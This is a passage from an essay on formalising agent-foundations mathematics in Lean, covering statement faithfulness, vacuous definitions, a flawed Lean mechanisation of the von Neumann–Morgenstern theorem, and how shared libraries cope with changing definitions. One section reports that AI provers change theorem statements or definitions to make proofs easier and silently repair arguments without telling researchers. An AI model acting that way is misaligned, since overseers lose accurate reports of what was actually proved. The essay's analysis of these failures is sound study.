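Tsoukalas and colleagues went further in convex optimisation by leaving the algorithm's learning schedule blank in a Lean file and having their system look for a schedule and a proof together. It found a schedule with a better guarantee than earlier work had achieved. Researchers in agent foundations could leave part of a definition blank in the same way. When Wentworth and Lorell's lemma turned out to be false for KL divergence, for example, they might have asked a system to find another measure of error for which it held. But a system could choose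 a measure that is always zero, which would make the lemma true but useless. The researchers would have to list enough properties of a good measure to exclude such answers, and writing that list is much of the work of finding a definition.

AI systems have also helped to pose questions. In graph theory, experiments with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs and constructions, helped people formulate two variants of an old conjecture. The team's prover then proved one of them, and its failed attempts at a related statement led people to simplify the conjectures. An older program, Graffiti, posed a conjecture about graphs in 1996, and the same prover settled it thirty years later. But these conjectures relate concepts that mathematicians had already defined, and none of them required a new concept for something that people understood only informally.

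However, Resolution's founders think current models are worse at choosing definitions than the best human researchers. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because researchers have mostly chosen definitions themselves. Neither Mayer nor Duclaux and colleagues report asking an AI system to choose the central definitions, so their projects cannot show whether one would have done well.

AI systems may fail to answer even a precise question. Tsoukalas and colleagues had an AI system translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean, and their prover settled 44 that people judged to be correctly stated and previously unproved. That was in May 2026, with models that are now old, so the share would probably be higher today. As that share rises, agent foundations will need a larger supply of precise questions. Mayer's paper ends with five new ones that AI systems could start work on now.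 All five concern the gap between the two measures that Kosoy defined in July, and answering them would not show whether those are the right measures for a theory of agents.

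## Whether the formal statement says what the researcher meant

Mayer's readers still have to read the definitions and the formal statements, because Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, not that the statement means what its author intended.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, gives the example of a theorem named primes_are_odd. The name suggests that every prime number above 2 is odd, but the theorem assumes both that p is prime and that p is 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous (it applies to no cases), and Lean accepts it. Milder faults are harder to spot. A statement may include an extra condition and so prove less than its author claims, or lack a condition and so cover cases the author did not mean.

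### Why the gap is wider in agent foundations

A reader checking the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem has to understand one line about powers of whole numbers. Most theorems in number theory take more reading, but they use old definitions that people agree on and that large parts of Mathlib depend on. If somebody mistyped the definition of a prime number, proofs of familiar theorems would fail throughout the library.

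There are few familiar theorems against which to test a new definition of agency. Its author may be the only person who knows what it should cover, and even they may not be sure. Readers can compare the Lean version with the paper, but if the paper's definition is itself a guess, a perfect match only shows that the Lean version makes the same guess.

Lean's conventions can also settle an open question by accident. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 to 0. This does little harm in most mathematics. But in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain to take the five-dollar bill has to divide zero by zero to compute its expected payoff for the ten. Lean gives 0, so the agent's expected payoff is 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. Someone could then prove in Lean that this agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, even though taking the five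 is the mistake that Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of agency to rule out.

### A safe agent that cannot exist

Suppose a researcher decides that a safe agent should do no harm, whatever the world turns out to be like. An agent is a function from observations (O) to actions (A), and a world determines which actions are harmful after which observations:

```lean
def Safe {O A : Type} (agent : O → A) : Prop :=
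  ∀ (harmful : O → A → Prop) (o : O), ¬ harmful o (agent o)
```

This looks strict but reasonable, and Lean accepts it. Somebody can then prove that a safe agent makes a profit of at least a million dollars after every observation:

```lean
theorem safe_agents_get_rich {O A : Type} (agent : O → A)
    (profit : A → Nat) (h : Safe agent) (o : O) :
    profit (agent o) ≥ 1000000 :=
  (h (fun _ _ => True) o trivial).elim
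```

The proof uses the world in which every action is harmful. A safe agent would have to do no harm even there, which is impossible. Assuming that the agent is safe therefore leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The same proof would show that a safe agent makes no profit. Lean gives no warning, because the proof contains no "sorry" and uses no unusual axiom. In a real paper the contradiction might come from conditions several pages apart, and an AI system might use it to prove one theorem after another before anybody became suspicious.

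Sanity lemmas are an easy way to guard against a formal statement that doesn't match what the researcher meant. The researcher could try to prove that some agent is safe, and the obvious candidate is one that always shuts itself down. The attempt would fail, and an AI system could quickly prove that no agent is safe as long as there is something to observe.

It is also worth proving that some agent is not safe, such as one that always sets off a bomb. This lemma guards against a definition that every agent satisfies. Here the definition has the opposite fault, that no agent satisfies it, so the lemma is true but would falsely reassure a researcher who stopped there.

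Finally, the researcher could test a case where the answer is already known. If only one world is possible, a safe agent should be one whose actions are harmless in that world. But the researcher cannot express this case, because Safe does not take a set of possible worlds as an input. Adding that input would repair the definition. The robot near the staircase could meet its specification only because the modeller had ruled out floors too wet for any controller to handle. With a suitable set of worlds, all three lemmas are true.

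### A Lean version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A published mechanisation has a similar fault, in a theorem that underlies much of agent foundations. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the theorem as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment".

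The agent ranks lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. It must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its ranking must be transitive. Independence requires that if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers p mixed with any third lottery to q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. Continuity normally requires that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

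Li's version of continuity also applies when q is as good as p. Suppose p and q are both an apple, r is an orange, and the agent prefers apples. The axiom then requires some gamble between an apple and an orange to be better than getting an apple for sure. But independence implies that every such gamble is worse, as Li proves in the same paper. So the only agent that satisfies all the printed axioms is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function represents its preferences. Li's code for constructing a utility function is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, which is correct for this agent.

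The fault lies where Li claims to be more precise than the usual presentation. Li requires mixtures to contain some of both lotteries, and lists this as an advantage because it avoids trivial cases. The classical axiom requires only a mixture as good as q, so when q is p, the trivial mixture that is all p satisfies it. A short repair is to apply Li's axiom only when p is strictly better than q and q strictly better than r, and to deal with ties separately in the proof. Li's argument that the utility function is unique up to a change of scale does not use continuity, so the fault does not affect it.

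Li came close to finding the problem. The paper describes checking the known special case, that agents who maximise expected utility satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence. A check of continuity would have failed for every agent with a strict preference. Li also includes a sample agent that compares shares in four companies. It rates every lottery at least as good as every other, so it is indifferent between them all and satisfies the axioms. A lemma that some agent satisfies a definition is therefore too weak if an agent with no strict preferences is enough to prove it. The lemma should require an agent with at least one.

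### What the paper proves about alignment

Li defines an aligned AI system as one whose preferences satisfy the axioms and some further conditions, but the printed code contains no theorem about such systems. One condition is supposed to make the system avoid catastrophes. For any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there must be a lottery that the system likes at least as much. Every system meets this condition, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. Requiring a strictly better lottery would at least exclude systems whose favourite lottery risks a catastrophe. But unless somebody also repaired the continuity axiom, no system would have strict preferences, so none could count as aligned if any outcome were catastrophic.

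The condition about deferring to people is the wrong way round. As Li explains it, if people prefer p to every lottery that they consider worse than q, the system should prefer p to q. In the Lean code, p and q are swapped in the premise, so the system has to favour the lottery that people like less. Under the definition as printed, only a system that is indifferent to whether a catastrophe happens counts as aligned. If somebody repaired continuity alone, and people's own preferences satisfied the axioms, a system that ranked everything in the opposite order from people would count as aligned, and one that shared their preferences would not.

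Li also claims to prove that reward models, which developers train to predict people's choices, have complete and transitive preferences if the data contain no direct contradictions. In the code this result is an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and as printed it is false. Li's models compare lotteries by expected utility by default, but a user can replace that default. For example, a user could define a model that prefers lottery p to lottery q and makes no other comparisons. If the data contain only the comparison p over q, the model fits them. The axiom then implies that the model can compare any two lotteries, but it can't.

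Other claims have even less formal support. The only lemma about safe exploration repeats an assumption from the definition it concerns. Li describes a verified limit on regret (how much worse a system does than it could have done), called verified_regret_bound, and a tool that certifies learning systems, called certify_learner, but neither name appears in the code listings. Even for the main theorem, the Lean code in the appendix only constructs the utility function and proves some basic properties. Li then completes the argument in ordinary mathematics.

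### How often AI systems change the meaning

Training gives AI systems a particular incentive to drift from the intended statement. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train most provers on Lean's verdict alone, so a prover earns the same reward for the wrong theorem as for the right one. An extra assumption makes a theorem easier to prove, and an assumption that nothing can satisfy makes it trivial. The same applies if the system can edit the definitions. A stricter definition of "safe" makes every theorem about safe agents easier to prove, and a definition that no agent meets makes them all trivial. The Manifund proposal reports a mild case, in which Claude Code changed a definition to simplify a proof.

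Jana and colleagues cite results from ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples. The best AI system wrote a statement that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the examples, but one with the right meaning for only 11.2%, so more than four in five of the accepted statements were wrong.

The team's own benchmark includes 771 test theorems, from an older proof library and a textbook, that have no Lean version online to copy. Claude Code produced a version with the right meaning in at least one of four attempts for 41.9% of theorems, and OpenAI's Codex did so for 34.1%. Adding the team's system, AIProver, raised these figures to 79.8% and 62.4%. Somebody still has to pick the correct attempt out of the four, and these theorems come from settled mathematics. A paper in agent foundations whose definitions exist nowhere else would probably be harder to formalise.

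AI systems also repair faulty arguments without telling the researcher. Jana and colleagues cite another benchmark, FaithformBench, on which this was pervasive. The resulting theorem may be sound, but the researcher doesn't learn that the original argument was wrong. Knowing that can be valuable. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, reconsidered how they measured error because they learned exactly where their proof had failed.

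### What each safeguard leaves open

Researchers can write the definitions and statements themselves and have an AI system write only the proofs. Mathematicians supplied the formal statements even for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Jana and colleagues cite an expert review that found Claude good at repairing proofs but poor at definitions. Researchers also have the advantage of knowing what they meant. But someone who overlooked a case when choosing a definition will probably overlook it again when typing the definition into Lean.

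Comparator protects those statements while an AI system works on the proofs. But in an example from *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), the researcher's file, or challenge, requires the solution to supply a definition as well as a proof. The solution must define a number called "large" and prove that 37 is less than it. Defining "large" as 38 meets the challenge, though few people would call 38 a large number. Comparator would also protect the faulty definition of Safe just as it would a good one. Proof checkers can have faults too.

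An axiom audit lists the axioms a proof depends on. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a library that runs "#print axioms" on all 56 of its declarations at every build, and the build fails if the list of axioms has changed. Such an audit would have exposed Li's axiom about reward models in any theorem that used it, but it would have missed the continuity axiom, which is written in Lean as a condition in a definition. An audit also misses theorems with unmet conditions. The lecture notes describe a project that builds the functions of a scientific calculator from a single operation, where some results depend on a condition that nobody has shown anything to satisfy. The project labels those results honestly, but an axiom audit does not flag them. The game theory library includes an example that meets its one outside assumption, that players'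 declared intentions are truthful, and another that violates it.

Other tools compare the Lean code with the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, which looks for a Lean counterpart to each numbered definition and theorem. A language model judges whether the two match, and an ordinary program traces whether the proof is complete, so the model cannot make an unproved theorem look proved. In a project about sets of whole numbers, the Lean version of the main theorem was weaker than the original because it let a constant depend on the set, whereas the original has one constant that works for every set. The same mistake would make the natural latents theorem much weaker. If C could depend on the distribution and the latent, one could choose it large enough whenever there were errors, and only the easy case with no errors would need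 a proof.

Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects with two language models, and it classified about 92% correctly with each. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that Lean contained a faithful and complete version of an item, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only about half of the faithful and complete items, of which there were just seven. LeanTrail checks the Lean against the paper, so it would miss the faulty continuity axiom in Li's paper, which is the same in words and in Lean. It also does not examine running text, which is where Li's claims about regret appear.

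Somebody else's mechanisation of the same theorem may reveal a fault that the paper and the code share. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) mechanised this theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, seven years before Li. They used the classical continuity axiom, which still holds when there are ties. Their proof file, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* (Parsert), also includes the sanity lemma missing from Li's code, that every agent who maximises expected utility satisfies continuity. That lemma is false with Li's axiom. But a second version helps only if somebody compares it with the first, and Li does not cite Parsert and Kaliszyk's version.

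The most reliable way to compare two versions of a statement is to prove in Lean that one implies the other. The reader who had independently written the natural latents conjecture did something close to this with Lorell's proof. The field is so small that few theorems will have a second person willing to do this, but an author can write sanity lemmas alone.

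## Whether a shared library survives changing definitions

Sanity lemmas, like all theorems in a library, are useful only while people still use the definitions they depend on. If agent foundations researchers replace most of their definitions within a year or two, a shared library could take more work to maintain than it saves. Nobody has measured how often they do this, but the field's posts record several changes of mind in enough detail to tell which parts of a library each would have broken.

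### The basic object of infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a good test case because Kosoy and Appel, who published its first posts in 2020, annotated their definitions as they changed their minds. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff across a set of probability distributions.

It is hard to say how such an agent should learn. Suppose a light will turn red or green. If it turns red, the agent receives 1. If it turns green, the agent chooses between a safe bet, which pays 0.5, and a risky one. Under hypothesis A, the light turns green with probability 0.2 and the risky bet pays 0. Under hypothesis B, the light turns green with probability 0.8 and the risky bet pays 1.

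| Choice if green | Value of the plan on A | Value of the plan on B | Worst case | Worst case after seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky bet | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Safe bet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Before the light changes, the better plan is to take the risky bet. But if the agent then sees green and updates both hypotheses in the ordinary way, the safe bet looks better and the agent abandons its plan.

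Kosoy and Appel avoid this by storing each hypothesis as a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure, which gives weights to outcomes as a probability distribution does, except that the weights need not add up to 1. The number b records what the agent would have received, on average, from the outcomes it has now ruled out. The value of a payoff f is

E(f) = the lowest value of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in the set,

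where m(f) is the payoff weighted by m. After green, hypothesis A has a total weight of 0.2 and b = 0.8, and hypothesis B has a total weight of 0.8 and b = 0.2. The risky bet is worth 0 + 0.8 on A and 0.8 + 0.2 on B, so its worst case is still 0.8. The safe bet's is still 0.6, and the agent keeps to its plan. Kosoy and Appel call a set of pairs an infradistribution if it meets seven conditions.

### How its definitions changed

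The upper completion condition gave the most trouble. Two different sets can assign the same value to every payoff. For example, adding a copy of a pair, but with a larger b, never changes the lowest value. To get a single representative, Kosoy and Appel add every pair that leaves all the values unchanged. They then had to decide whether to allow pairs where m has negative weights, as long as b is large enough to make up for them. Allowing these pairs makes one important theorem cleaner, while excluding them simplifies some other things. Appel recalled that they had changed their minds about three times as they came across new results.

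They also deleted the first numbered definition in their post on the basic theory, a distance between two measures, after realising that they needed weak convergence. Under weak convergence, two measures are close if they give nearly the same average to continuous functions.

Kosoy later changed the basic object by proposing a logic whose statements are sets of measures with a total weight of at most 1, and with no number b. In this logic, "P and Q" is the overlap of the sets for P and Q. Kosoy wanted every operation to be continuous, so that a small change in the inputs makes a small change in the result, but "and" is not continuous. Let P say that a particle is exactly at 0, and let Q say that it is exactly at t. As t shrinks towards 0, Q approaches P, but "P and Q" remains a contradiction until t reaches 0, where it becomes P. Kosoy added notes to the proposal saying that "and" and "for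 all" worked only on finite sets. In 2023 researchers on the MATS training programme tried several other settings for the logic and found none that worked. They could not tell whether the problem was technical or a sign of something deeper. A simpler version works on finite sets, but the full logic still has no working semantics, meaning no consistent account of what its statements refer to.

Some of these changes would have broken far more of a Lean library than others. Some facts about infradistributions depend only on E. For example, the value of an even mixture of two payoffs is at least the average of their values, because no pair can give either payoff less than its own worst case. Theorems proved from a short list of such properties would have survived every change to upper completion, while proofs about the individual pairs in a set would have broken. Dropping b would have broken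 even more, since people would have had to restate every theorem that mentions b.

### Logical induction, Cartesian frames and factored sets

Logical induction has been much more stable. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it in 2016. They treat an agent's beliefs as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so a price of 0.3 represents a probability of 30%. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

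One reader disliked the proposed name, and another asked what would happen without the limit on the traders' computing power. But researchers still use the original definition ten years later, and the Manifund proposal lists logical induction among the results to mechanise. The definition probably lasted because the same paper proved that logical inductors exist and derived a long list of desirable properties from that one condition.

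Garrabrant's later work changed faster. In October 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, each of which consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a function that maps each combination to the resulting world. In May 2021 Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, which are meant for questions about time and cause. A factored set is a set with several ways of dividing it up, such that choosing one part from each division always picks out exactly one element. For example, the four results of tossing two coins form a factored set when divided by the first coin and by the second.

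Cartesian frames and factored sets overlap. If each combination of options in a Cartesian frame leads to a different world, every world can occur, and both sides have at least two options, then the worlds form a factored set with two factors. Most frames don't meet these conditions, so most theorems about frames don't apply to factored sets. The theorems are still true, but less useful to someone who has moved on to questions about time. Stating them more generally would not have helped much, because Garrabrant had changed the question as well as the definition.

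A single survival rate for the whole field's definitions would hide how much of the mathematics each change affects, which is most of what matters. It would also be hard to estimate from these cases. If every definition had an even chance of surviving each year, one in 1,024 would last ten years. If the chance were 90%, about one in three would. Logical induction's survival is hard to reconcile with the lower figure, but people remember it because it lasted, and they have forgotten many other definitions from 2016. Kosoy's measures of simplicity changed within months, and Lorell considered a new error measure for natural latents that the theorem turned out not to need.

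### Three layers of a library

A library for agent foundations would have three layers. General theory, such as measure theory, convex sets, decision processes and the logic of provability, would be at the bottom, followed by the field's own definitions and then theorems about them. Changing one of the field's definitions can break the theorems that depend on it but not the general theory. Infra-Bayesianism needs a lot of general theory. Appel wrote that the first three theorems were fairly elementary and that somebody had probably proved them in more generality elsewhere.

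Much of the basic mathematics is already in Lean. Mathlib includes signed measures, which can have negative weights, and Markov kernels, which describe random steps from one state to another. It has gaps in information theory, though. In October 2025, *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* reported that Mathlib had a definition of KL divergence but few theorems about it, and that nobody had yet submitted a definition of entropy. Research on natural latents constantly uses both KL divergence and entropy.

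Several newer libraries cover neighbouring subjects:

- FormalSLT, which *From Agents to Axioms* describes, covers statistical learning theory in about 20,000 lines. Its 412 theorems include several standard limits on how much worse a learner can do on new data than on its training data. AI agents proposed the changes, and automatic checks decided which to accept.
- Zhang, in *RL Theory in Lean*, covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which an agent's action and the current state fix the chances of each next state. The library proves that Q-learning, a standard way to learn which actions pay best, converges. Its files follow Mathlib's structure so that Mathlib can absorb them easily.
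- Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, present a library meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. It has definitions of systems that move between states, and its planned contents include Turing machines with limited time or memory.

For provability, there is the Foundation library that Duclaux and colleagues used. None of these libraries is a complete match. Kosoy's agents must use limited computing power to learn about environments far more general than a finite decision process. CSLib's first tool for measuring running time counts only the steps an author has marked, and it cannot be used to prove that no faster algorithm exists. Still, the missing pieces are ordinary mathematics that others, such as ARIA, also need.

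The middle layer contains little. It includes the programs for open-source game theory, Berns's older library of similar programs, and the definitions in Lorell's proof.

### How Mathlib handles a changed definition

Mathlib's contributors change its definitions all the time. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes generalisations and reorganisations as "exceedingly common", and says that code written for one version may not compile with the next. Most repairs are simple, because most changes only rename something. Mathlib keeps the old name for several months, and anyone who uses it sees a warning that gives the new one.

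A change in substance takes more work to repair, but *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) points out that it can also bring improvements without extra work. If a contributor proves a theorem without one of its assumptions, Lean can flag every later theorem that no longer needs that assumption. On paper, nobody could check all the articles that cite a fifty-year-old result. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) advises people to pick a definition, start, and expect to revise it often, since it is hard to know which properties they need without experimenting.

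Mathlib has even survived a change of language. Lean 4 could not run Lean 3 code, so contributors moved about a million lines across over ten months in 2022 and 2023, with the help of an automatic translator. They left more than 5,000 notes where the translation was imperfect, and about 1,500 remained in 2025. But Mathlib has about thirty maintainers and many more contributors, while agent foundations has far fewer people, who also have other work to do.

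Changing a definition can cause more trouble when no proofs break than when some do. The running example in *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a function that forces a number x into the range from lo to hi. One version takes the smaller of x and hi, then the larger of that and lo, while another does the two steps in the opposite order. They agree whenever lo is at most hi, and every proof in the example file works with either. But if lo is 5, hi is 0 and x is 7, the first version gives 5 and the second gives 0. If the second version replaced the first, someone who had approved theorems about the first would not know that their meaning had changed.

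Che and colleagues built a tool that records what a reviewer approved, including every definition the statement depends on, and asks for a new review only if any of this changes. They tested it on 229 revisions of Mathlib files, treating all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions as approved. Only 118 theorems, fewer than 1%, needed a new review. The text of 78 of those theorems had not changed.

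The low figure is encouraging, but it applies to single revisions over ten weeks, and the test excluded revisions that did not compile with the same snapshot of Mathlib. It also comes from mature mathematics. A change to the definition of an infradistribution would affect nearly everything in a library about infradistributions. The tool would then save little reviewing in the upper layers, though it would confirm that the bottom layer was unaffected.

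### Whether AI systems can make the repairs

Che and colleagues tested whether an AI system could repair proofs by removing the proofs of some theorems and asking Qwen3.5-122B, a model anyone can download, to restore them. It restored 37 of 41 proofs in small examples but only 7 of 31 in Mathlib files. Much stronger models exist, including the one that mechanised Fermat's Last Theorem, so these figures are weak evidence of what is possible now.

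*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) finds that some AI-written proofs about computer programs depend on details of how the program is written, so they can fail when the program is rewritten, even if its behaviour stays the same. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite proofs using strategies labelled by Lean version. The rewritten proofs were more likely than the originals to work in later releases of Lean.

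Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, launched a library called *Tau Ceti* in July 2026 that will test AI maintenance on a larger scale. People direct and review its plans, and AI systems write and maintain all of the code. Lean FRO is also working on tests that detect when a change in one project damages others that depend on it.

Definitions are harder to repair than proofs. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that AI-written definitions tend to be harder to maintain and more likely to be wrong than human-written ones. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had an expert review an AI-written library as if it were meant for others to use. Only one of its 62 definitions was both correct and reusable. The audit took a week, and most of the rewriting took about two more. The files were tidier afterwards, but the basic definitions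 and lemmas that other files depend on were still bloated.

People could instead change the definitions and leave only the proofs to AI systems, as in the Manifund proposal. Che and colleagues' tool lets a reviewer lock a statement, then rejects any edit that alters its meaning. No such edit got through in 344 runs, although the model tried to restore a missing assumption.

### When a library pays for itself

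A simple model can show how much changing definitions matter. Let F be the first cost of mechanising some mathematics and E the one-off gain from checking it. Let R be the yearly gain from reuse, M the yearly upkeep, and s the chance that the definition survives any given year. The library yields R − M in a year only if the definition has survived that long. It survives one year with probability s, two years with probability s², and so on, so the expected number of useful years is

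T = s + s² + s³ + …

Every term contains a factor of s. Taking it out leaves 1 + T, so T = s(1 + T), which gives T = s/(1 − s). Therefore

net value = E + (R − M) × s/(1 − s) − F.

If s is the probability that a definition survives each year, its expected number of useful years is 1 when s is 0.5 and 9 when s is 0.9. A definition that is somewhat more likely to survive each year can therefore be worth several times as much to a library.

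The next two cases use invented figures, all in hours of researchers' time. The first is a general library about sets of probability distributions. It takes 200 hours to build and 10 hours a year to maintain, and saves other people 60 hours a year. The mathematics is old, so checking it is worth only 10 hours. The second is a new theorem about a new definition of agency. With AI help it takes 60 hours to mechanise and 10 hours a year to maintain, and saves 20 hours a year. Checking it is worth 80 hours, because it has a one in five chance of catching a mistake that would waste 400 hours.

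| Net value in hours | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General library | −184 | −140 | 260 |
| New theorem | 21 | 30 | 110 |

The general library depends on reuse, so it is worth building only if s is at least about 0.79. Old mathematics should meet that threshold easily. The new theorem is worth mechanising even if people are almost certain to drop its definition within a year, because as s approaches zero the gain from reuse disappears but the net value is still E − F, which in this case is 20 hours. Thurston's objection about rewriting is therefore a strong argument against a library of new definitions but a weak one against checking a new theorem once.

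The result depends heavily on F. By the earlier estimate, mechanising a ten-page paper by hand would take about 560 hours before upkeep, so the gain from checking would have to be seven times as large to cover it. AI systems have made it worthwhile to mechanise theorems that nobody expects to reuse, just to check them.

The model treats checking and survival as independent, but they are related. A mistake in a theorem matters less if people were about to drop the definition anyway. A failed proof may also lead them to drop it, saving the time they would have spent building on it. The model also treats the chance of survival as constant, although a definition that has lasted ten years is more likely to last another year than one introduced last month. If maintaining the code takes more work than reusing it saves, the researcher can stop updating it and keep it with the version of Lean that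 checked it, which doesn't make the theorem any less true.

### Mechanising a whole theory at once

In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should translate whole theories, with all their definitions, lemmas, examples and proofs, instead of one statement at a time. They argue that a single statement is easy to translate only if somebody has already built the theory around it. They also hope that large formal libraries will help people find new abstractions by revealing patterns that different subjects share.

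The attraction for agent foundations is that a researcher could change a definition in the written theory and have an AI system produce a new Lean version of everything, instead of repairing the old library. Projects of the necessary size already exist. *AutoformBot* (2026) turned 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. But *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) points out that many such projects mainly test AI systems and do not try to build a reusable library.

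Making a good shared library still takes a lot of human work. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to mechanise nearly all of a logic textbook in 85,000 lines of code. Experts spent about six person-months on it and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems.

One fault they corrected was in a rule that allows a step from "y has this property" to "everything has this property", provided that y is arbitrary. The textbook states this condition at the end of a long definition, and the AI agent left it out. Without the condition, one can go from "if y is even, then y is even" to "if y is even, then every number is even". Lean accepted the faulty definition. Later, agents repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule and could not tell whether the proof was hard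 or the definition was wrong. This would be even harder to tell in agent foundations, where there is no textbook to consult.

Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026), in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, tested whether AI-written definitions are good enough to build on. They had five AI models write Lean definitions for eight theories, including random walks and the price of anarchy in games. Another AI agent then used these definitions to state five layers of results, from basic properties to recent research, and recorded each result it could not state properly. When the models worked from the textbooks' own wording, only 40% of the sets of definitions supported every later result. For the best models, the figure was 50%. Many of the faults showed up only in the later layers, when there was more to rewrite.

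The average rose to 77.5% with cleaned-up definitions, and every set by Claude Fable 5.1 passed. But Pan and colleagues had used the later results to find the edge cases and assumptions that the original definitions left out. Agent foundations researchers cannot do this for a new definition of agency, because the later results do not exist yet. Theory-level autoformalisation therefore reduces the work of changing a definition, but it does not make the new definition more likely to last.

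Someone would also have to compare the new library with the old one. Min and colleagues explain that no automatic check of whether two formal statements mean the same thing is both reliable and widely applicable. Proving that each implies the other is not enough. For example, n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n are both true, so each implies the other, but they are about different operations. So after a definition changes, people would have to reread the important statements.

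A cheaper part of Pan and colleagues' method would suit the field better. They asked an AI judge whether each set of definitions would support later work. The judge was 65% accurate when given only the definitions, and 85% accurate when also given unproved formal statements of their basic properties. Writing those statements and running the judge cost 48 cents, about 11% of the $4.32 it cost to write the definitions, so a researcher could afford it even for a definition that lasted only a month.
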